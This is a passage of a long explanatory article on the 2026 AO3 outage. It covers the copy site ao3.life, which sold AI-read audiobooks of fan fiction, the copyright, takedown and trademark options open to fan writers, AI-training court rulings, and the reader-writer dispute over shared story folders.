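The first is the purpose of the use. Ao3.life offered the story for the same purpose as AO3, to let people read it, and charged for the audio. The OTW wrote in June 2025 that US law treats an audio recording as derivative rather than transformative, meaning it adapts the work without making a new one. Copyright law has an exception for copies made accessible to people who can't read ordinary print, but it covers specialised nonprofits and government bodies that serve those readers, not a shop open to everyone.

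The second factor, the nature of the work, also favours Hannah. Courts protect fiction more strongly than factual writing, and unpublished work more strongly still, which would matter to writers whose drafts were on the site. The third factor is the amount used, and ao3.life took everything.

Ganesh's best argument would have been about the fourth factor, the effect on the market, because Hannah gives her story away and so lost no sales. But the factor also covers the potential market, and fan writers have one. According to *Is Fanfiction Legal?*, a guide updated in October 2026, a reworked Harry Potter fan story debuted at number one on the New York Times bestseller list. A writer who has chosen not to sell yet can therefore lose part of that potential market when a stranger sells the story first.

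The homepage's claim to be saving AO3 would not have helped much. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that a nonprofit's lending of scanned books was not fair use, even though it was noncommercial, because the scans served the same purpose as the printed books. Ao3.life had a weaker case, since it charged money and had not bought copies of the works it used.

### Whether the sale endangered other fan fiction

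Many fans feared that the audiobooks would weaken the legal position of all fan fiction. A headline over Bartolome's article said that the fallout was "putting fandom's protections at risk". The Pitt News' *The monetization of fanfiction presents a real threat to creative freedom* makes a similar argument about bound copies sold on Etsy, but acknowledges that the sellers are usually not the writers.

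This is mostly wrong as a statement of law. A court judges fair use one use at a time. If Rowling sued Hannah, the court would consider what Hannah did with Draco, which was to post a free story. Ganesh's sale of an audiobook without Hannah's consent would not make her a commercial publisher. Studios also don't lose their copyright by tolerating fans, so a visible seller doesn't oblige them to sue everyone else. The OTW raises the commercial question about fans who want to earn money from their own work, and says they face "a more difficult legal question".

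The harm that fans fear could happen in one indirect way. If companies showed that people would pay for fan fiction audiobooks, a studio could start licensing them, then argue that free stories were costing it licence fees. Eleven sales are poor evidence of a market for these audiobooks.

The practical worry, that studios will send more legal threats, is better founded. Syfy's article describes a prominent Anne Rice fan whose first warning was a letter from the novelist's lawyers, telling her to stop all fan fiction or face a lawsuit. A fan may have a good fair use defence and still give up because defending a case is too expensive for a hobby. More such letters can therefore reduce the amount of fan fiction without any change in the law. Fans were confused in 2020 too. Fansplaining's *The Money Question 2*, a podcast episode about that year's apps, brought in a copyright professor who also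 writes fan fiction, after what one of the hosts called "really really muddled commentary" from panicking fans.

### Sending a takedown notice

Hannah's cheapest option is a takedown notice under section 512 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which doesn't require a lawyer or copyright registration. Under the law's safe harbor, online companies don't have to pay damages for what their customers post if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material when the copyright owner reports it.

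A takedown notice has more force when it goes to a company that could lose its safe harbor by ignoring it, such as the one that rented Ganesh the servers. Most of the roughly 2,000 requests that Ganesh counted presumably went to the site's own address. The safe harbor for hosts covers material stored at the direction of a user, but Ganesh's agents had chosen the stories on ao3.life. Removing a story on request therefore did not protect Ganesh against a claim for having copied it.

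The procedure would run as follows:

1. Hannah finds out which company hosts the site and looks up its agent for notices in the Copyright Office's directory.
2. She sends a signed notice with her contact details, identifying her story and the page on ao3.life where the copy appears.
3. She states that she believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use, that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she is the owner or acts for the owner.
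4. The host promptly removes the copy or blocks access to it, and tells Ganesh.
5. Ganesh can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
6. The host must then restore the copy after 10 to 14 business days, unless Hannah tells it that she has filed a lawsuit.

The fourth step would have been awkward for ao3.life's host, because Ganesh had packed the stories together by the hundred. The host could have asked Ganesh to remove Hannah's work, cut off access to the packed file that contained it, or cut off the whole site. If the host had cut off the site, a single valid notice would have achieved much more than a message to Ganesh.

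A counter-notice must include the sender's name, address and telephone number, and the sender must accept the authority of a US court. This strongly discourages people who want to stay anonymous, though nyuuzyou sent one in the Hugging Face dispute. Notices also expose the person who complains. Under AO3's *DMCA Policy*, AO3 gives the uploader the details of anyone who sends it a notice, and may publish a redacted copy. Other hosts may do the same, so a writer who hides their identity behind a pen name might prefer to send the notice through an agent.

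Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe the other side damages and legal fees. A federal appeals court also held in *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) that senders must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. Neither rule should worry Hannah. She might turn out to have no copyright, given the dispute over section 103(a), but an honest mistake about a difficult legal question would not make her claim knowingly false.

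The system is weak because no host has to take part. The U.S. Copyright Office describes compliance as voluntary, since a company that ignores a notice only loses its safe harbor. A host with no business in the United States may not care about that loss. *Sample DMCA generator for authors*, from the science fiction and fantasy writers' association SFWA, says of many such sites that "there is little which can be done".

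### Suing for damages

A lawsuit would be harder. Only the owner of a right can sue over it, so Hannah would have to bring the case herself, and the OTW couldn't do it for her. The OTW's legal team gives general information and helps fans find lawyers, but answering a fan's question doesn't make the team that fan's lawyer.

Section 411 of the copyright statute requires the author of a US work to register it before suing. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that the Copyright Office must act on the application before the author can sue. The 2020 fee schedule charged $45 for one work by one author, and $800 more for a fast decision. Hannah might need that fast decision if Ganesh sent a counter-notice, since she would have about two weeks to file a case and ordinary applications can take months. She would also have to state on the form what earlier work her story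 is based on, which would put Harry Potter in a public record. A knowingly false answer can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

What she could win depends on when she registered. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* gives two ways to calculate the money. One is the owner's actual loss plus the infringer's profits. The other is statutory damages, a sum the court chooses without proof of loss, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work. Section 412 reserves statutory damages and legal fees for authors who registered in time. Because ao3.life opened on 1 November 2026, the rule works out like this:

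| Story | Can the author sue? | Statutory damages and legal fees? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before 1 November | Yes | Possible |
| First published 10 September, registered by 10 December | Yes, once registered | Possible |
| Published in 2021, registered after 1 November | Yes, once registered | No |
| Unpublished draft, registered after 1 November | Yes, once registered | No |

Hannah is in the third row, like nearly everyone else who posts fan fiction without registering it. She could recover only her losses and Ganesh's profits. She gives the story away, and the site sold about 11 audiobooks, so even if one of them was hers, the award would hardly cover the registration fee. The court could order Ganesh to stop, but the site has already closed.

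The sums would be very different for a writer who had registered. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect a problem. Ganesh would have had trouble claiming that, because ao3.life's homepage, as Cole reported, carried the line "Every work belongs to its author". Courts also presume wilfulness if someone knowingly gave false contact details when registering the site's domain name. Almost none of the 15.8 million entries that the site reported can have been separate works with timely registrations, but if all of them were, the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would come to about $11.9 billion.

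Many fan writers live outside the United States. US law protects their unpublished drafts whatever their nationality, and their published stories if the writer comes from a country that has a copyright treaty with the United States, as most do. They may also be able to sue without registering, because section 411 requires registration only for US works. Judges have disagreed about whether posting a story online from abroad also publishes it in the United States, which could make it a US work. Section 412 still denies foreign writers statutory damages unless they registered in time.

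### Reaching a teenager in India

Hannah would also need to know whom to sue. If the site's host is in the United States, she can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring it to disclose what it knows about the customer running the site. She doesn't have to file a lawsuit first, but she must attach her takedown notice and swear that she wants the name only to protect her copyright. The host may have only the name on a payment card.

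The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal for disputes of up to $30,000, would suit a case of this size, but it can't hear claims against people who live abroad. The writers therefore couldn't use it if Ganesh lives in India. A federal court would have to decide whether ao3.life had targeted Americans enough to give the court jurisdiction over Ganesh. If Ganesh is 17, as the apology says, the court would probably also need an adult to represent the defendant. Being 17 is not a defence to copyright infringement, but a 17-year-old may be unable to pay damages.

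Hannah would also have to start a new case in India to enforce a US judgment, because India directly enforces judgments only from certain countries, and the United States isn't one of them. The new case would be based on the US judgment.

Hannah might do better to sue in India from the beginning. India's Copyright Act of 1957 protects works from other treaty countries without requiring registration. It allows injunctions, damages and a claim to the infringer's profits, and its fair dealing exceptions are narrower than American fair use. The Act denies copyright to a film or sound recording that infringes someone else's work, but has no matching rule for written stories. Hannah would therefore avoid the express bar in section 103(a) of the US Act, although an Indian court could still ask whether her own use of Draco was lawful. Indian courts also issue orders against unknown defendants, named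 as "Ashok Kumar", which can require internet providers to block a site. She would have needed an Indian lawyer to pursue any of this, and the site was gone in a day.

### The name AO3

The OTW can't sue over Hannah's story, but it can object to others trading under its archive's name. It said in 2020 that it uses trademark law to stop app makers from passing their products off as official. US law can protect a name that the public associates with one organisation even if the name isn't registered, and this protection covers free services as well as paid ones.

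Ganesh was entitled to say truthfully that stories had first appeared on AO3. Using the name in the site's address is different, because it suggests that AO3 runs or approves of the site. The homepage strengthened that impression by presenting the site as a rescue of the archive. A court would look for evidence that people were likely to be confused. The OTW would have had some, but many of the people who complained clearly understood that the site was unofficial.

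A separate federal rule against cybersquatting, which means registering someone else's name as a web address to profit from it, allows damages of $1,000 to $100,000 per address. If the owner can't be found, the trademark holder can bring the case against the address itself. An international arbitration procedure can also transfer an address without a court. Both would have suited the OTW better than pursuing an anonymous teenager, but neither deletes any stories, and Ganesh could have moved the library to another address the same afternoon.

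The OTW's action against ao3.life may have been of this kind. The cease and desist action that Ganesh mentioned covered individual works, which sounds more like a copyright claim than a trademark one, so it may have come from a writer.

### Training a model on the story

Copyright law treats ao3.life differently from AI training, although some fans saw them as part of the same wrong. Ao3.life gave the public Hannah's story word for word. A company that trains a language model also copies the story, but it uses the copy to adjust the model's numerical settings, and customers normally receive other text. Nothing in Ganesh's account suggests that the site trained a model; it used one to read stories aloud.

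Two rulings from June 2025 show why the difference matters. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use because the purpose was so different from reading them. He did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a central library. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but only because the writers who sued had brought too little evidence of harm. Chhabria thought training would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books. That argument is relevant to fan writers, many of whom already fear that AI stories will crowd out theirs. But lost sales are harder to prove for something free.

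But in February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge had rejected fair use for a company that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Ross appealed. Single trial judges decided all three cases, and other courts don't have to follow their rulings. *Is Fanfiction Legal?* still described the AI decisions as the "first major rulings" in October 2026, and the law on training remained much less settled than the law on selling copies. None of the three cases dealt with a story that anyone could read for free on an open website, so they don't settle whether a developer could lawfully take Hannah's story from AO3.

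The rulings would have been little help to Ganesh. Both June cases concerned models that had not been shown to give users substantial copies of the authors' books, whereas an audiobook of Hannah's whole story is a substantial copy.

#### The Anthropic settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books in the *Bartz* case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Some fan writers might reasonably wonder whether they were owed a share.

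Hannah is not covered by the settlement, which applies to books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Each book also needed an ISBN or ASIN, the numbers that publishers and Amazon use to identify books, and a copyright registration. The author or publisher had to register the book within five years of publication. They also had to register it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. A story that exists only on AO3 has no ISBN or ASIN and is usually unregistered. A fan story that its author reworked, published and registered as a novel could qualify if the novel was among the downloaded books.

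Writers outside the settlement kept any claims they had. If Hannah could show that Anthropic had copied her story, she could still sue, but she would first have to register the copyright. She would probably be too late for the statutory damages that made the authors' case worth $1.5 billion.

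## Other copy sites, the archive's return and the dispute between readers and writers

When ao3.life closed on the evening of 2 November, AO3 would not return for almost two weeks, and other copy sites were already open. Minkel dates the first to the second day of AO3's shutdown, before ao3.life existed. Writers who had just got their stories removed from ao3.life therefore had to search the other sites and write to each one separately.

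### The other copy sites

The other copy sites included ao3.ca, blk-archive, fanfic.party and ficatlas. It is unclear how many stories each held, whether any charged, how they handled removal requests and which are still online. Bartolome treated ao3.life as the main offender, and later articles mostly described the rest as a group.

In *The World's Favorite Fanfiction Website Has Finally Returned After A Hack*, Parrish (2026) described "several AI-slop-powered imitators" filled with stories scraped from AO3 before it went down. Carpenter likewise mentioned a bunch of vibe-coded websites. This account is incomplete for ao3.life, because Ganesh's agents also gathered readers' folders and open Google Docs. Someone in a hurry could have loaded an old dataset instead.

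A writer can guess a copy site's source from the dates of its newest stories. If none is later than spring 2025, the site probably runs on nyuuzyou's dataset. If the site has chapters from October 2026, somebody must have added readers' files or a newer scrape.

Most of the copy sites don't seem to have charged readers. According to Bartolome's headline of 3 November, several clone sites were reposting stories and one was "even selling AI audiobooks". The others could still have carried advertising, taken donations or started charging later.

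Mind the Tags' podcast episode notes, *Elizabeth Minkel's missives from the AO3 shutdown*, list Fanlore's entry on another site, AO4.lol, next to its entry on ao3.life. The name is obviously a joke about AO3, but it's unclear from the notes whether the site held copied stories or made fun of sites that did.

A free copy site is not necessarily better for writers than ao3.life was. It can just as easily put a deleted story back in circulation, and AO3's rules forbid reposting whether or not anyone pays. Ao3.life at least gave an address for complaints, and its maker read the reaction and gave up. Most people lost their reason to visit such sites once AO3 returned, so some have probably closed for lack of interest, though their makers would still have the files.

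Most fans who discussed the copy sites seem to have disliked them. *CfP* (2026), a call for papers from the OTW's academic journal, Transformative Works and Cultures, describes platforms that used AO3 data as "largely excoriated". The near-even result of ao3.life's poll suggests that some people did like them.

### What the OTW told readers

The OTW had warned on 1 November, in Carpenter's paraphrase, that any site claiming to be an AO3 mirror was lying. This was true in a technical sense as well as a legal one, because a mirror had nothing to copy while AO3 was offline. Such a site could offer at best an old collection of stories.

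The rule was also easy to follow, because readers could rule out a site by the claim alone, without working out who hosted it or whether its login page was safe. It worked less well against sites that made vaguer claims. Cole quoted ao3.life's homepage as offering "AO3, saved before it slips away", which suggests a rescued archive without calling it a mirror.

According to Carpenter's summary, the advice covered phishing and unsafe downloads but did not address whether readers should be passing stories around at all. AO3's reposting rules apply only to what people post on AO3, so its volunteers could not remove a folder from Google Drive.

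Users who had just read warnings about phishing received emails from AO3 while the site was offline. These were notifications about kudos and new chapters that had been waiting to go out when AO3 went down, and the repair work released them. On 6 November the Organization for Transformative Works confirmed that the emails were real and no reason for concern.

### Should readers have shared the files?

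Few people defended the copy sites, but many defended the shared Google Drive folders, and the argument over the folders lasted longer. Parrish described a debate about the ethics of sharing stories outside "protected spaces like AO3", given the usual etiquette between writers and readers. By the middle of the month, Cosmopolitan had also covered the debate.

Fans called it a dispute between readers and writers, though many people are both. In *diva down*, a newsletter written at the start of the shutdown, Judd (2026) describes getting emails when people find Judd's own stories and a constant stream of others when favourite authors post. The shutdown cut fans like Judd off from their readers and a source of stories at once.

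#### The readers' case

Readers had obtained most of the files honestly. AO3 puts a download button on every story and has never asked anyone to delete their copies. When the site went down, people who relied on those files for accessibility, or who wanted something to read, could get copies from others who had saved more. The stories had already been free on AO3, so nobody lost a sale when readers shared them.

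Their best argument was about preservation. Coppa (2026) writes in *An Archive Of Our Own \o/!* that fans founded the OTW to provide access to fanworks and preserve their history. Coppa, who was one of those fans, quotes an account first published in 2013. AO3 now holds so much of that history that losing it would be a disaster. Judd had argued a few months before the shutdown that older, volunteer-run parts of the internet stood little chance as security got harder. If that is right, keeping copies on readers' own computers is a sensible precaution, because they would survive the loss of the OTW's servers. They may be the only backup for a story whose author has died or left fandom.

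The reply is that a backup doesn't need to be public, because a story is just as safe on a few hundred private laptops as in a public folder. The OTW had also said by the first evening that the stories were safe. Any doubts readers had about this would justify keeping their files, but not publishing them.

The argument from access is better, at least for stories that anyone could read on AO3 on 28 October, because their authors had already let strangers open and download them. But people wanted to share saved copies because AO3 was offline, and until it returned, a reader with a file from 2023 couldn't check whether the author had since deleted or locked the story.

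Accessibility is a strong reason to send a large-print EPUB to someone who needs one, and few writers would object. It is a weaker reason to put thousands of stories in a public folder, which everybody else can use too, including the people building copy sites.

#### The writers' case

Writers could also appeal to AO3's origins. The archive began on 17 May 2007 with a post by a fan called Astolat on LiveJournal, a blogging site. Fans were then angry about FanLib, a company that wanted to build a business on fan fiction. Astolat proposed a central archive without advertisements and listed the features it would need, including "allowing the poster to control her stories", which meant uploading, editing, tagging and deleting them.

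In the same list, Astolat asked for an archive run by fan fiction readers for fan fiction readers that would not hide from Google. So the founders intended AO3 to be both open and under the writers' control. These aims are compatible as long as a story stays on AO3, where anyone can read it until the author decides otherwise, but the author loses that choice over a copy in a shared folder.

Cole notes that writers use the archive lock to keep bots out and to limit how far a story spreads beyond its intended audience. The writer whose locked stories turned up on ao3.life complained of having "0 control" over them. Someone who writes explicit stories under a pen name may have deleted one because a colleague found it, and a reader who uploads the old file won't know that.

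Readers could answer that this control was always partial. Writers can't control copies that have already been downloaded, and AO3 has never pretended otherwise. But that doesn't mean writers have agreed to everything they can't prevent. AO3 asks its users to respect a deletion and not repost the work, which allows a reader to keep a copy of a deleted favourite but not to share it in a public folder.

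Writers also lost contact with their readers. Judd writes that there is "literally no greater dopamine hit" than the emails AO3 sends when somebody has found one of Judd's stories. Someone who reads the same story in a Google Drive folder leaves no kudos or comment and doesn't add to the visit count, so the writer never finds out that anyone read it there.

This complaint is weaker for those weeks, because nobody could comment on AO3 then, whether or not they used the folders. Readers could also go back and comment later. When the site returned, Rusak (2026), in *AO3 Is BACK UP!!! Fanfic Lovers Rejoice as Site Returns!*, told fans to download the stories they loved but to leave the author a comment and kudos if they did. That is good advice, but it depends on readers remembering, and it can't help with a deleted story, which no longer has a page to comment on.

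Overall, the stronger arguments support readers who save stories and writers who object to having those copies published. Fans also helped each other without copying stories. Transformative Works and Cultures mentions threads on Reddit and elsewhere for tracking down works and authors and exchanging recommendations. These were less satisfying than saved EPUBs, since many of the recommended stories were unavailable until AO3 came back, but they left the decision about copying to the author.

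#### Why the two sides were so far apart

Minkel thinks the rift is much older than the shutdown. In the LiveJournal years, fans usually posted stories where they also talked to one another, so a reader had often exchanged a few words with the writer. AO3 separated the stories from the conversation. It has since drawn many readers with few ties to the fandoms the stories came from, and some of them treat fan fiction as "content", like a television series on a streaming service.

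This would explain why so many people uploaded stories without thinking to ask, and why writers felt insulted. But there is no data on who filled the folders. Long-standing fans had the largest collections and best remembered the archives that had vanished, so they may have uploaded more than newcomers did.

### The 100 comments sent to Fansplaining

Minkel also used a web form to ask fans what they thought, for the article that Fansplaining published on 20 November. Minkel wanted to hear from people outside social media, where the angriest posts spread furthest. Responses came in so fast that Minkel closed the form at 100. They totalled 42,000 words, an average of 420 each.

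Minkel asked for comments from fans and "especially fic writers" in a form titled *Fansplaining/AO3 Outage*. It had one large box for "Your thoughts" and others for details such as how long the person had been in fandom and what name to use. Respondents could use a pseudonym but had to give a working email address.

The comments are good evidence of what upset committed fans and how they reasoned, but not of how many fans held each view. People chose to respond, and someone who had happily read from a shared folder for two weeks and then gone back to AO3 had little reason to write 420 words about it. The form also favoured writers, and its cap meant that only people who saw it early could respond.

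The form may also have influenced the answers. It listed "readers vs writers" among the topics and linked to Minkel's 2024 article on the appetite for fan fiction, so respondents knew roughly what Minkel thought before they began. It also had no fixed questions, so a respondent who didn't mention locked stories, for example, may still have had a strong opinion about them. Comparing readers with writers would require a survey that asked everyone the same questions, like the one by Alfassi and colleagues, but theirs closed more than two years before the shutdown.

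Academic research will take longer. Transformative Works and Cultures published its call for articles on the shutdown on 23 November, with a deadline of 1 March 2027. The suggested topics include ownership and the ways fans shared and archived their personal collections.

### AO3's return

AO3 came back on Sunday 15 November, in the middle of the night in New York. So many people tried to log in at once that the site seemed to be crashing again, Minkel wrote. The OTW had expected this and added a delay before pages loaded. Anyone who still saw the downtime notice was to refresh the page. On Tumblr, fans proposed making 15 November a holiday.

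The OTW had reopened the site early by leaving some features switched off:

| Feature | On 15 November | On 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stories, bookmarks and kudos | Available | Available |
| New accounts | Closed | Open since 17 November |
| Downloads | HTML only | HTML only |
| Importing stories from other sites | Off | Off |
| User and collection icons | Hidden, not deleted | Hidden |
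| Automatic deletion of old drafts | Paused | Due to have resumed on 29 November |

Of the missing features, the OTW has restored only new accounts. People join AO3 by invitation, usually after waiting in an online queue, and the queue reopened on 17 November. Keaten's figure of nearly 2 million new accounts in 2025 comes to about 5,500 a day, so the 19 days without invitations probably delayed about 100,000 people. They couldn't read locked stories until they had accounts.

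The restriction on downloads is mostly an inconvenience. An HTML file opens in any browser, including on a phone, and free programs can convert it to an EPUB. The restriction is more of a problem for people who read on an e-reader and don't know how to convert a file, so for them the EPUBs in the shared folders still had an advantage over AO3 after it returned. The restriction does little to hinder scraping, because the HTML file contains the whole story and is easier for a program to process than a PDF.

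The loss of AO3's import tool affected writers who had posted elsewhere during the shutdown. The tool fetches a story from the web address where its author has posted it. Without it, an author who had put five chapters on a forum had to paste them in by hand.

AO3 went down again on Thursday 19 November, from 11:27 to 23:47 UTC, for what the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) called preventative maintenance. The OTW had warned at the end of October that if it reopened AO3 in a limited state, it might have to close it again without much notice. In its latest update, on 4 December, the OTW said it was still working with the security firm on what it needed to do before restoring downloads, importing and icons, and couldn't say when they would be back.

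#### The deadline for drafts

The pause on draft deletion lasted until 29 November, but the deadline was easy to misread. AO3 shows a deletion date at the top of each draft, 30 days after the author created it, and the OTW didn't change those dates to reflect the pause. A draft created on 10 October still showed a deletion date of 9 November, even though it was safe for almost three more weeks.

Nobody could start a draft while the site was offline, so the newest draft from before the shutdown dated from 29 October and turned 30 days old on 28 November. All unposted drafts from before the shutdown were therefore due for deletion together on 29 November. Writers had two weeks to save them, if they had heard about the deadline and could still log in.

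### What writers did afterwards

During the worst of the argument, some writers said they would delete everything they had on AO3 as soon as they could log in. Some may well have done so, but there is no published count. Minkel wrote on 20 November that people were posting, reading and commenting again, but doubted that things were back to normal.

AO3's total number of works can't show whether writers deleted many of them. If writers had deleted 1% of the 18,820,000 works that the OTW counted in late October, the archive would have lost 188,200. But at the 2025 rate of about 7,100 new works a day, new works would replace them in about 26 days. Writers had also saved up chapters and stories during the shutdown, and posting them would hide the deletions sooner. The total in mid-December could therefore look normal even after many deletions.

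There is also no figure for locking, which doesn't change the total. Someone could estimate it by comparing the number of stories visible with and without an account, but would need the same two numbers from before the shutdown. Locking has very likely increased, given what happened after the 2025 scrape.

Other writers chose to keep their stories in more than one place. On 9 November, Scheherazade (2026) announced in *Archive of Our Own down* that two works from AO3 were now also on the writer's own website. They would stay on AO3 too, so that "all my eggs won't be in one basket". A third story was too explicit for the new site, a common difficulty for anyone leaving AO3. Fans of the pirate comedy *Our Flag Means Death* made a zine about the outage, in the tradition of the printed fanzines that came before any archive.

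A second copy protects a writer against the next shutdown but also gives scrapers another page to find, often on a site with no equivalent of the archive lock. The writer chose to post this copy and can take it down, which is not true of a copy in a shared folder.

AO3 has changed very little, as far as outsiders can tell. In its updates up to 4 December, the OTW announced no new policy on downloads, locking or scraping. Downloads are limited to HTML for now, but the OTW has promised to bring the other formats back. It declined to describe its security changes, so it may also have tightened its limits on automated copying. Readers can still save any story they can open, and AO3 still depends on them to ask before they share it.
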